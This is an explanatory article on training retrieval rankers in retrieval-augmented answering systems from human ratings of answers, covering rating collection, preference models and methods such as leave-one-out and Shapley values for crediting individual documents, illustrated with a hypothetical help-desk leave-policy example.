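# Training retrieval rankers from human ratings of language model answers, and when to review and retrain them

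## How an answering system ranks documents, and where ratings enter

Retrieval-augmented generation uses a search engine and a language model to answer questions. The search engine finds relevant documents, and the model writes an answer from them instead of drawing only on what it learned in training. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google result pages, work this way. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes them, working alongside the company's older ranking systems. The same design is also used with much smaller collections. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from the clinical guidelines of NICE, the British body that advises on treatment.

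Many of these systems ask readers to judge the answer with a thumb up or down, a grade, or a choice between two versions. These answer ratings can train the system to produce answers that people rate more highly. Much of the interest is in training the ranker, the component that decides which documents the language model reads. This is difficult because people rate answers, while the ranker has to learn about documents. Few studies address this problem with ratings from real people. Many instead use automatic scores, which a program computes, such as overlap with a reference answer or a score from another language model. These are weaker evidence of what human readers would prefer.

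### From question to answer

For example, a staff help desk might run such a system over a company's personnel documents. An employee asks how much unused leave carries over into next year. Of the three relevant documents, A gives the current rule of five days, B gives the superseded rule of ten, and C gives general background on leave but no figure. The old ranker puts B first, and the employee reads that ten days carry over.

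Three components produced that answer. The retriever fetched candidate documents from the whole collection. The ranker scored each candidate against the question, sorted them and kept the best few. The generator, a language model, then wrote the reply from the question and those documents. Real systems typically rank paragraphs or other chunks of text instead of whole documents, and some split a complicated question into sub-questions before searching, as Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *NExT-Search*.

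For a question *q* and a document *d*, a ranker returns a single score, *s*(*q*, *d*). The system passes the documents to the generator in order of score. Only the order matters, so adding ten to every score for a question would change nothing.

The retriever computes a score too, but in a way that makes it much faster. Long before any question arrives, a neural network turns each document into a vector (a list of numbers, often a thousand or more) and the system stores it. When a question comes in, the network turns that into a vector as well, and the score is the dot product of the two:

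*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*)

Comparing stored vectors takes so little computation that a system can search millions of documents in milliseconds. However, the network encodes each document before anyone has asked a question. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on one such model, explains that the stored vectors have to preserve whatever evidence a later question might need. The vectors for A and B would probably be very close together, since the two documents share a subject and most of their wording and differ in a figure and a date.

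A typical ranker, called a cross-encoder, reads the question and the document together as one text, so it can relate any word in one to any word in the other. The rankers in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), a family of models from Alibaba, do this with an ordinary language model. The model reads the pair, and the score depends on how likely it is to continue with "yes" or "no".

Reading a question and a document together gives better judgements, but none of the work on the document can be done in advance. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), ranking a whole collection this way takes one run of the model per document for every question. For the collection that Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) searched in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, that would be 8.8 million runs, one for each passage. So the ranker scores only a shortlist. In a typical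 arrangement from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a word-matching retriever called BM25 fetches 100 candidates and the ranker keeps ten. Even on a shortlist, ranking adds a noticeable delay, which *DualView* (2026) puts at 20 to 40 milliseconds for large rankers and 200 to 400 milliseconds for rankers that reason before they score.

A ranker can therefore promote only documents that the retriever has found. If document A is not among the 100 candidates, training the ranker will not put it first.

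### Learning from labels and clicks

Ranking models traditionally learned from relevance labels. An assessor reads a question and a document and marks how well the document matches the topic. Training then adjusts the model until its scores agree with the marks. One common method handles each pair alone and penalises the model for rating a relevant document as probably irrelevant, or the reverse. Another works on two documents at once, a relevant one *d*⁺ and an irrelevant one *d*⁻, with a penalty such as

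max(0, *m* − *s*(*q*, *d*⁺) + *s*(*q*, *d*⁻))

which falls to zero once the relevant document outscores the other by a margin *m*. Retrievers usually learn from a relative of this penalty that sets one relevant document against many irrelevant ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give it in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* as

−log [ exp *s*(*q*, *d*⁺) / Σ exp *s*(*q*, *d*) ]

where the sum runs over the relevant document and all its rivals. Labels of this kind are expensive, and therefore sparse. In one widely used set of 6,980 questions, Tian and colleagues count an average of 1.1 relevant passages per question, which surely leaves many good passages unmarked.

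Search engines filled the gap with clicks. They log clicks, time spent on the page and quick returns, and feed these back into the ranking model. A person who opens the first link on an ordinary results page, leaves at once, then opens the second and stays there has in effect judged both documents. Dai and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which better ranking attracts more users, whose behaviour supplies more training data. If the help desk had shown a list of links, the employee might have opened B, noticed an old date, gone back and opened A, giving the system separate evidence about each document.

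Both sources of training fall short once a language model does the reading, for unrelated reasons.

### A relevant document may not help

Relevance labels record whether a document matches the topic of a question, but the generator needs documents with utility, which is how much a document improves the answer written from it. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. For a question about the actor Donnie Yen's real height, a page where someone says they feel he is under 169 cm matches the question almost word for word but adds almost nothing to the answer. For a question about where a company's share price is heading, a quarterly report may never mention the future price, yet it provides facts an answer can start from.

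Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For a given language model, the utility of a passage is

utility = accuracy with the passage − accuracy with no passage

and a passage counts as useful if the difference is positive. The researchers tested four models, using an automatic score that checks whether a reference answer appears in the model's reply. On two of the three question sets that they compared with human labels, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence were useful to a given model. Part of the missing half follows from the definition. A model that already answers correctly leaves no room for improvement, and one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, got 36% of the questions in the Natural Questions set right with no passage at all.

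With the passages people had marked, that model answered 70% of the same question set correctly. When the researchers added the top twenty passages from a good retriever, accuracy fell to 61%, although all the marked passages were still there. With only the passages that the test had shown to be useful to this model, accuracy reached 80%. A ranker could not be expected to reach that ceiling, since the researchers found the useful passages by checking answers against the key. Utility depends on the generator as well as on the document, because each model did best with its own useful passages, next best with the human-marked ones, and worst with passages chosen for a different model.

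In the help desk example, a relevance assessor could reasonably mark both A and B as highly relevant. Publication dates might not separate them either, because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a recent page can reproduce a policy that is no longer in force. Utility does separate them. If the generator knows nothing about the company, A alone corrects its answer, while B or C alone leaves it wrong and so has a utility of zero. B is still more dangerous than C, because adding B to A can change the answer back to ten days. Testing one passage at a time misses this harm, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues list among the limits of their definition.

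Relevance still matters. Tian and colleagues compared the relevance of the documents supplied to a small Llama 3 model with the improvement in its answers, again measured by an automatic score. The correlation was positive but small, and it shrank as they supplied more documents. The better ranker still led to better answers. With two documents per question on one of their test sets, a cross-encoder improved the score by 11.6% over answering without documents, against 5.8% for BM25. Some highly relevant documents barely improved the answer, but there was no sign of documents of low relevance bringing large gains. This suggests that cases like the quarterly report are uncommon, at least for questions as plain as theirs (one asks for the definition of an aviation weather warning). Their score may also have biased the result in favor of relevance, since it measured how closely an answer resembled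 documents that assessors had already judged relevant.

### Readers who no longer click

Clicks are becoming a scarcer signal. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), of the Pew Research Center, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. The study was observational, and the questions that trigger an overview may need fewer clicks anyway, although the difference held when the researchers controlled for question length and form.

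A randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) points the same way. Over a thousand people installed a browser extension that, for some of them, silently removed the overviews. On searches that would trigger an overview, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. A June revision put the fall at 39.8%, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. When the overview was at the top of the page, the first-ranked result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Participants reported the same satisfaction with their searches either way. Because clicks can fall by more than a third without a change in reported satisfaction, a missing click is now only weak evidence against a document when training a ranker.

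Google still prints links beneath its summaries, but a help desk that returns only an answer collects no clicks, which leaves only the rating. Dai and colleagues point out that a thumbs-down does not show whether the system split the question badly, fetched the wrong documents or misread the right ones. Working out how much each document or decision contributed to the rating is the problem of credit assignment. In late 2024, Allan, Choi and colleagues listed training retrievers from feedback on answers alone as an open research problem in their workshop report, *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI*. In 2026 the search company Baidu was still using language models' judgements to fill this gap in its production system.

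### Three places for a rating to act

Ratings can change the order of the documents. If enough employees reject answers that came from B and approve answers that came from A, a ranker trained on those ratings should score A higher, which gives the generator better material. Order can affect the answers even when the selection stays the same. Tian and colleagues gave their model fifteen documents in BM25's order and then in reverse, with the best match last. On one test set, reversing the order reduced the improvement over answering without documents from 13.3% to 9.2%, by the same automatic score.

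Ratings can also help the system choose among drafts. It writes several answers to the leave question and shows the one that people would probably rate highest. No one rates the drafts before the employee sees one, so the system needs a substitute for human ratings, such as a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict new ones. This method doesn't change the ranker. It requires the system to write several answers to each question, and it helps only if at least one draft gives five days as the answer.

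Finally, ratings can train the generator itself, so that it writes differently from the same documents. It might learn to notice that A and B disagree and to report the rule now in force. Dai and colleagues propose using feedback to retrain both retrieval and generation, but they did not test this. Training the generator, unlike training the ranker, cannot change which documents the generator receives. If the ranker passes along only B, a careful generator can at most warn that the document looks old. It could give the right figure only if it had memorised the rule, and that memory would be wrong as soon as the company changed the rule again.

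## Collecting ratings of answers, and what the ratings measure

Ratings can improve a system's ranking or its writing, but most people don't leave them. The few who do are not a representative sample of readers, and they seem to respond to an answer's appearance as well as its substance. A company can gather judgements in several ways, which differ in how much effort they require from readers and how much information they provide.

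| Form of rating | Cost | What it records | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | One click | Approval or disapproval, with no reason | Ordinary users |
| Grade, often from one to five | A few seconds' thought, often in a pop-up | A degree of satisfaction | Users, paid raters |
| Choice between two answers | Writing a second answer, and reading both | Which answer is better, though both may be bad | Visitors to comparison sites, paid raters, experts |
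| Written reason | A minute or so of typing | What is wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | A minority of users, experts |
| Behaviour, such as copying an answer or asking again | Nothing for the reader, but work to interpret | An ambiguous hint | Every user |

### How often people rate, and who they are

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant at work. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, a help desk that answers 1,000 questions a month would collect about six ratings. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 thumbs-down in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, although users repeated a question more than 10,000 times in those sessions.

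Older figures are higher. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 19% of conversations with a research chatbot Meta ran in 2022 contained at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People trying out a research chatbot probably expect to judge it, unlike people at work. Most users seem willing to rate occasionally. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point. Of 78 who gave reasons for not rating, 27 hadn't known they could.

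People choose whether to rate and which answers to rate. Very good and very bad answers may therefore be over-represented, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Anthropic's Claude. The effect can be large. If one in 50 unhappy readers leaves a rating but only one in 200 happy readers does, a system that pleases 80% of its readers would collect equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down.

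Paid raters avoid this problem because the company chooses which answers they see and can get several opinions on each. Meta used them to check its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with three crowdworkers voting on each message. The crowdworkers judged messages with a thumbs-up to be good more often than other messages, and messages with a thumbs-down much less often, so the users' ratings carried information about quality.

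Experts cost more, but they can tell whether an answer is correct. In the help desk example, an employee who believes the ten-day answer may well give it a thumbs-up, while someone in the personnel department would reject it. Nam and colleagues note the same risk with their developers, who could be happy with subtly wrong code or annoyed by a correct reply they didn't understand.

A language model is the cheapest rater, but it tends to miss answers that annoy people. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether real users had reacted well or badly to an answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89.1% of the answers users reacted well to, but only 61.5% of those they reacted badly to.

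### Written reasons

A written comment can show what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down alone cannot. For example, "Ten days was last year's rule" points to an outdated document, while "too long" points to a problem with the writing. However, only 152 of the 526 ChatGPT users had ever added a comment to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such comments help. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions and had a language model simulate user feedback. A small language model repaired 42.7% of the errors without the feedback and 77.9% with it. On complaints from 1,000 real conversations, the figures were 26% and 53%. Another language model judged what counted as a repair. It agreed closely with human checkers on the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of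 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly on the real complaints (0.24), so the second pair of figures is much less certain.

The researchers then looked at planted errors that a larger model had repaired only when it had the feedback. A language model judge preferred the repaired version to the unrepaired one just 54.6% of the time. Using an automatic judge in place of people could therefore lose much of what their comments add.

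Some complaints concern only the person who makes them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first answer may still suit other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints this way, and it classified 47.9% as applying to anyone who asked the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. This sorting matters for a ranker because a complaint from one employee on an unusual contract should not lower a document's rank for the whole company.

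### Behaviour as a rating

Every session gives some evidence of how the reader reacted, but it is hard to interpret. An employee who copies the answer about leave may be about to use it, or may be pasting it into an email to ask whether it is true. An employee who presses the regenerate button may have disliked the answer or just want to see another. Hong and colleagues make the same point about sharing, which can express satisfaction or a complaint.

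People's follow-up messages are usually clearer. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and it found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its labels matched those of two human readers in 75% of a sample. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, probably because people who want a better answer have to say so, while satisfied people can leave.

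The earlier *WildFeedback* (2024) also found more dissatisfaction than satisfaction. About 12.8% of 148,715 longer conversations contained a sign of either, and dissatisfaction was two and a half times as common. *WildReward* (2026) sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the ambiguous ones, which still left about 186,000 graded answers. A model inferred these grades from what people wrote, so they are weaker evidence than grades people gave directly.

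### Turning choices into scores

A choice between two answers produces no number, so training needs a way to turn many choices into scores. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / [ exp(*r*ᵢ) + exp(*r*ⱼ) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)) ]

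Only the difference between the scores matters, as with a ranker's scores for documents.

Suppose 100 employees compare an answer that gives five days with one that gives ten, and 75 choose five. The odds are three to one, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the ten-day answer scores 0, the five-day answer scores 1.10, and putting these scores into the formula gives 75%.

The scores become more useful with more answers. Suppose a third answer, which says only that leave depends on the contract, beats the ten-day answer by 60 votes to 40. Its score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model then predicts that the five-day answer would beat the vague one two times in three, although nobody has compared them. With thousands of choices, a program searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded choices most probable. The method assumes that one scale can describe everyone's preferences,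 which is a strong assumption when readers want different things.

Some comparison sites collect votes on rankers directly. In *RankArena* (Abdallah, Abdalla and colleagues, 2025), two rankers order documents for the same question, and a person votes without knowing which ranker produced which order. People can also compare finished answers together with the documents behind them, or reorder a whole list by hand. Records like these would suit ranker training well because they keep the documents and the vote together. However, the site had only 102 user votes, spread over 36 models, when the paper appeared. Users and a language model judge agreed 74.2% of the time, but that figure is uncertain with so few votes.

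### Keeping disagreement

We can't tell from the score of 1.10 why 25 employees preferred ten days. They may have misread the question, or have older contracts under which ten days is correct. This loss of information is easier to see with a grading scale. Suppose ten people grade two answers from one to five. The first answer gets ten threes, and the second gets five ones and five fives. Both average three, but the second answer suits half its readers perfectly and fails the other half.

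Recording the share of people who gave each grade keeps the two apart. The first answer becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the second (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). A model can learn to predict these shares with the penalty

−Σ *p*ₖ log *p̂*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of raters who gave grade *k* and *p̂*ₖ is the model's prediction. The penalty is lowest when the two match. The average is still available, as Σ *k* *p̂*ₖ, but so is the share of readers who would give the answer a one. Choices between answers allow the same treatment: training can aim for a probability of 0.75 for the five-day answer instead of recording a plain win.

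Measuring how often raters agree requires several ratings of the same answer, which few collections have. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people chose which of two sentences needed a citation more, but only one person judged each of the 2,596 pairs. The best of eleven language models matched the human choice 62.7% of the time. Whether that is poor depends on how often two people would have agreed, which one judgment per pair can't show. A help desk could pool ratings from employees who ask the same question and receive the same answer, if the period is too short for raters' standards to change.

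### What voters preferred in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public record of people choosing between answers written from search results. On the project's website, two anonymous models searched the web and answered a visitor's question side by side, in random positions, and the visitor could vote for one. The site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks from March 2025. The users came from 136 countries, and only about a fifth of their questions asked for a simple fact. Arena (2026), which now publishes the rankings, reports a total of 247,944 votes on 22 models by late February 2026.

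One vote for every two conversations is far more than any workplace tool collects, probably because people visited the site to compare models. This may also affect what they ask. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that conversations on Chatbot Arena, the site that hosts Search Arena, were shorter and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than conversations with a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks.

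To check that users were not voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the votes carry information, but two reasonable people often disagree about which answer is better. The experts were not necessarily right when they disagreed with a user, since only the user knew the reason for the question.

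Miroyan and colleagues then looked for features of the winning answers. They added the difference in a feature *x* to the Bradley-Terry model, whose scores here belong to the models that wrote the answers:

log [ P(*i* beats *j*) / P(*j* beats *i*) ] = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + β (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

A positive coefficient β means that answers with more of the feature won more often than the models' scores alone would predict. The right-hand column below converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer with one standardised unit more of the feature beats an otherwise equal rival.

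| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two rows are the most troubling. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, which suggests that many voters noticed the citations without checking them. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. People cast the votes, but a language model classified whether each cited page supported its claim, on a sample of about 800 conversations.

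These are all correlations. Nobody added irrelevant citations to an answer to see whether it would win more votes. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful material, and answers with more citations may come from a more thorough search. The researchers also estimated the coefficients for length and number of citations separately, so the citation coefficient may partly reflect length.

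The preference for longer answers also depends on the setting. The length coefficient fell to 0.156 for simple factual questions, so a help desk might see less of this preference. In the Chinese logs, where people saw one answer at a time, Hong and colleagues found that wordiness was the most common failing among badly received answers. A long answer may look thorough next to a short one but annoy someone who sees only that answer. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups of users differ in many other ways.

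### Why experts preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reached a different result with answers to scientific questions. They analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers from the SciArena collection, and 169 choices by annotators with doctoral-level training from the ResearchQA collection. In both, people preferred answers that drew on more diverse sources but contained fewer citations overall.

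Their measure of diversity is the entropy of the citations,

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. The effects in ResearchQA were larger, at 11.7 points up and 6.5 points down, but they come from a much smaller sample.

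Much of the conflict with Search Arena could come from what each analysis held constant. Hou and colleagues compared the number of citations between answers of equal length and diversity. When diversity is fixed, an extra citation often repeats a source the answer already cites, which readers may find tiresome. Miroyan and colleagues did not control for diversity, so the answers with more citations in their data would often have had more sources too, and their advantage could come from the sources. People in both studies may have preferred more sources and fewer repeated citations.

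The two collections also differ in where the documents came from. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved documents, so the number of citations reflected only how the model wrote. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so an answer with more citations may also have had better material. One comparison there supports this: a version of Perplexity's sonar-pro model that read more search results won 63.9% of its contests, against 57.6% for the version that read fewer. A similar comparison between versions of GPT-4o found no significant difference. This matters for training a ranker because a preference for answers with more citations is worth learning only if it reflects a preference for well-chosen sources.

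The studies also used different raters. Hou and colleagues' experts could open the cited sources and had the background to judge them, while Search Arena took votes from anyone who visited. In ResearchQA, people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a fault only a careful reader would notice. Language model judges tested on the same answers did not penalize these mismatches to a comparable degree.

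These results are correlations too. Testing for causation would require showing people the same answer with different citations, but Hou and colleagues ran that test only on language models. When they gave the references false dates or scrambled titles, the models became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. When they paired the titles with the wrong web addresses, which would keep readers from finding the cited sources, the models became only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it.

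A count also doesn't show where the citations are. In Ando and Harada's comparisons, people often wanted a source for medical statements and for sentences containing numbers. In the leave answer, the sentence with the five-day figure most needs a citation.

### Inferring satisfaction with AI overviews

Most readers of an AI overview never rate it, so Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried to infer readers' satisfaction from their behaviour. They used 6,589 searches from the logs of an unnamed company's search engine, where a pop-up had asked users to grade the overview from one to five. They also ran a laboratory study in which 31 people graded overviews for 554 queries. They could test their predictions against human grades in both datasets.

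The logs recorded how long the overview and the ordinary results stayed on screen, which results people clicked, how long they stayed on a page and what they searched for next. On a traditional results page, a visit of more than 30 seconds to a clicked page counts as a sign of success. When the results page includes an overview, such a visit might mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it answered well and made the reader curious about something related. The method therefore gives a language model the query, the overview and the text of any clicked page, and has it interpret each action in turn before predicting a grade.

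The model was trained on four-fifths of the logged searches, and its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.46 with the users' own grades. The best older method that also used behaviour reached 0.41. When the researchers removed behaviour from the input to an untrained version of the model, its correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35, so behaviour helps, but the query and the overview already supply most of what the model can predict. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in grades, and the typical prediction was wrong by about one grade out of five. That may be accurate enough to detect a fall in satisfaction across thousands of searches, but it is not a reliable guide to any single answer. The predictions are also biased because the model learned only from people who chose to respond to the pop-up.

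Wang and colleagues also tested several automatic scores of whether an overview was faithful to its sources. On the same logged searches, these scores barely correlated with users' satisfaction (0.03 to 0.08). The scores may be poor, or readers may be unable to tell when an overview departs from its sources. In either case, a company that wants faithful answers will have to measure faithfulness separately from satisfaction.

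## Turning a rating of an answer into labels for documents

Each rating covers a whole answer, which may draw on several documents, so training a ranker on these ratings requires deciding how much credit each document gets. The system can copy the rating to every document, test the documents separately or in combination, or ask a language model which ones the answer used. These methods often disagree about the same document, and the more careful ones need many more ratings.

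Some researchers do not divide the rating among documents. The FITS study of chatbots that search the web asked raters which step had failed, and a system called Pistis-RAG gives one label to the whole list of documents.

### The leave question with every combination of documents

Suppose the help desk's ranker passes on all three documents about leave: A with the current rule of five days, B with the superseded rule of ten, and C with general background. To find out what each one contributes, the company has the generator answer the question from every possible combination of documents. It then asks a panel of staff whether they would accept each answer. The hypothetical results are:

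| Documents supplied | Share of raters who accept the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.1 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 |

With no documents, the generator satisfies a fifth of the panel, perhaps by telling people to check their contract. Document A raises acceptance the most. Document C raises it a little, but only when A is there to supply the figure. Document B lowers acceptance, and lowers it most when A is also included. In normal use, readers would see only the answer from all three documents, so the company would know only that 60% accept it.

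### Copying the rating, or testing each document alone

The simplest method copies an answer's rating to every document retrieved for it. A, B and C all get 0.6, so the ranker learns nothing about which of them should come first. If other documents about leave were retrieved for lower-rated answers, B rises above them along with A.

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called eRAG, which gives the generator one document at a time and scores each answer separately:

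label(*d*) = score of the answer written from *q* and *d* alone

With the panel's ratings as the score, A gets 0.8, C gets 0.2 and B gets 0.1. That is the right order, and the panel has to judge only three answers.

Salemi and Zamani used automatic scores instead of human ratings, and tested how well the resulting document labels predicted the quality of the final answer. On the Natural Questions set, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.53, against 0.22 for human relevance labels. The human labels were at a disadvantage because they applied to whole Wikipedia pages, and the test counted every passage on a marked page as relevant. The generator also had only 60 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

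The correlation fell as the generator received more documents, because each document is labelled without considering the others. B's label is only 0.1 below the score with no documents, although adding B to A lowers the score by 0.3. Testing each document alone also misses documents that help only in pairs. One page might say that staff in Lyon are on the French contract, and another might give the leave allowance under that contract. Neither page alone tells someone in Lyon how much leave they get, so each would look useless.

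### Removing one document at a time

Removal, often called leave-one-out, starts from the full set and takes out a single document:

credit(*d*) = *v*(all documents) − *v*(all documents except *d*)

where *v* is the share of raters who accept the answer. For A this is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, for B it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and for C it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The panel has to judge four answers, and the result for B now shows how much harm it does in the company of the others.

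The method fails when two documents contain the same information. Suppose the ranker sends the generator document A and an exact copy, and 80% of raters accept the answer whether the generator sees one copy or both. Each copy then gets a label of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, although removing both would cut acceptance to 20%. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same failure in dividing royalties for training data. Two owners with nearly identical data could both get almost nothing, even if the model depended on that data.

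Retrieved candidates often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long documents such as company reports, financial filings and research papers. In one of its two collections, 52% of questions needed a fact that at least two of the retrieved candidates supplied. A language model annotated the data, and two people checked a sample.

They then tested four models, each on 25 to 32 questions that it had answered correctly and where the document stated the needed fact more than once. Hiding only the copy that the dataset listed as the evidence left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, while hiding every copy left 20% to 53% correct. Hiding only the listed copy would therefore suggest that most of these answers didn't depend on the document, when many did. The samples are small, but the effect appeared in all four models.

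Duplicates can also hide a bad document. If two pages repeat the ten-day rule, removing one leaves the other to mislead the generator, so the labels understate the harm from each. Repetition may also increase the harm. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased repetition could change a model's belief more readily than the same number of different documents.

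A company can avoid this problem by removing all the copies of a fact together. The credit then goes to the group, and the ranker needs to send only one copy. When Yuan and colleagues used software to find the copies, removing the ones it found had 78% of the extra effect of removing every copy on the annotated list.

### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values measure each document's effect in combination with every possible set of the other documents. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A document's Shapley value is the average change in acceptance when it is added to the generator's input, taken over every possible order of adding the documents one at a time.

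Three documents have six possible orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 each time. It arrives after B alone in one order, adding 0.4, and after C alone in another, adding 0.7. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.5. The average is

(2 × 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.55

The general formula, as Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) give it in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, groups the orders by the set *S* of documents that have already arrived:

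φ(*d*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *d*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of documents and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *d*. This gives −0.20 for B and 0.05 for C. The three values add up to 0.40, which is exactly the difference between acceptance with all the documents (0.6) and with none (0.2). The credits from removal add up to 0.3, which corresponds to nothing in particular.

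| Method | A | B | C | Answers to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the rating | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Each document alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Removal | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 8 |

Duplicates no longer get zero credit. With A and its copy, whichever is added first contributes 0.6 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.3 on average. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the same case with two identical AI models and treats the result as a weakness, because Shapley credit doesn't show that one of them is redundant. A ranker that can send only a few documents would learn to send both copies, even though the second place would be better used for something new.

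The larger obstacle is the number of ratings needed. The panel has to judge eight answers instead of one, and with ten documents it would have to judge 1,024. Rating each of the eight answers a hundred times would take 800 ratings for a single question. If users rated answers as often as Google's developers rated their coding assistant, a help desk that answers 1,000 questions a month would need about eleven years to collect 800 ratings, even if every question were about leave.

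Randomising which documents are included would at least let every ordinary rating count towards all three credits. The system could include each document independently with probability one half and have each reader rate the resulting answer. The company would then compare the average rating of answers with a document and without it. In the example, answers with A average 0.70 and answers without it average 0.15, a difference of 0.55. The same comparison gives −0.20 for B and 0.05 for C. These differences match the Shapley values in this example, although the two calculations can differ when documents interact in more complicated ways.

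Copying the rating to every document works if the documents are selected at random. With 800 ratings, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.03, small enough to be confident about A and B but not about C. However, half the readers would get an answer written without A, and most of them would reject it. Ordinary logs avoid this problem, but the old ranker selects the documents in them. If it always sends A and B together, their effects can't be separated, however many ratings are collected.

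### Replacing the raters with a calculation

Researchers usually avoid the expense of human ratings by using an automatic measure instead. Nematov and colleagues measured how likely the generator was to write its original answer from each subset of ten documents. They searched exhaustively for the documents whose joint removal made that answer least likely, then checked how many of these each method had ranked highest. On the Natural Questions set, Shapley values found 70% to 80% of these documents, while removing one document at a time found 52% to 62%. Kernel SHAP, an approximation that tests only a sample of the combinations, found 71% to 79% with 100 combinations and 67% to 75% with 32.

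These scores measure how much each document influenced the answer, whether or not anyone liked it. If the help desk had answered "ten days", document B would get a high score. The company could combine the two by multiplying a thumbs-down by each document's share of the influence, so that B received most of the negative rating. This would need only one human rating per answer.

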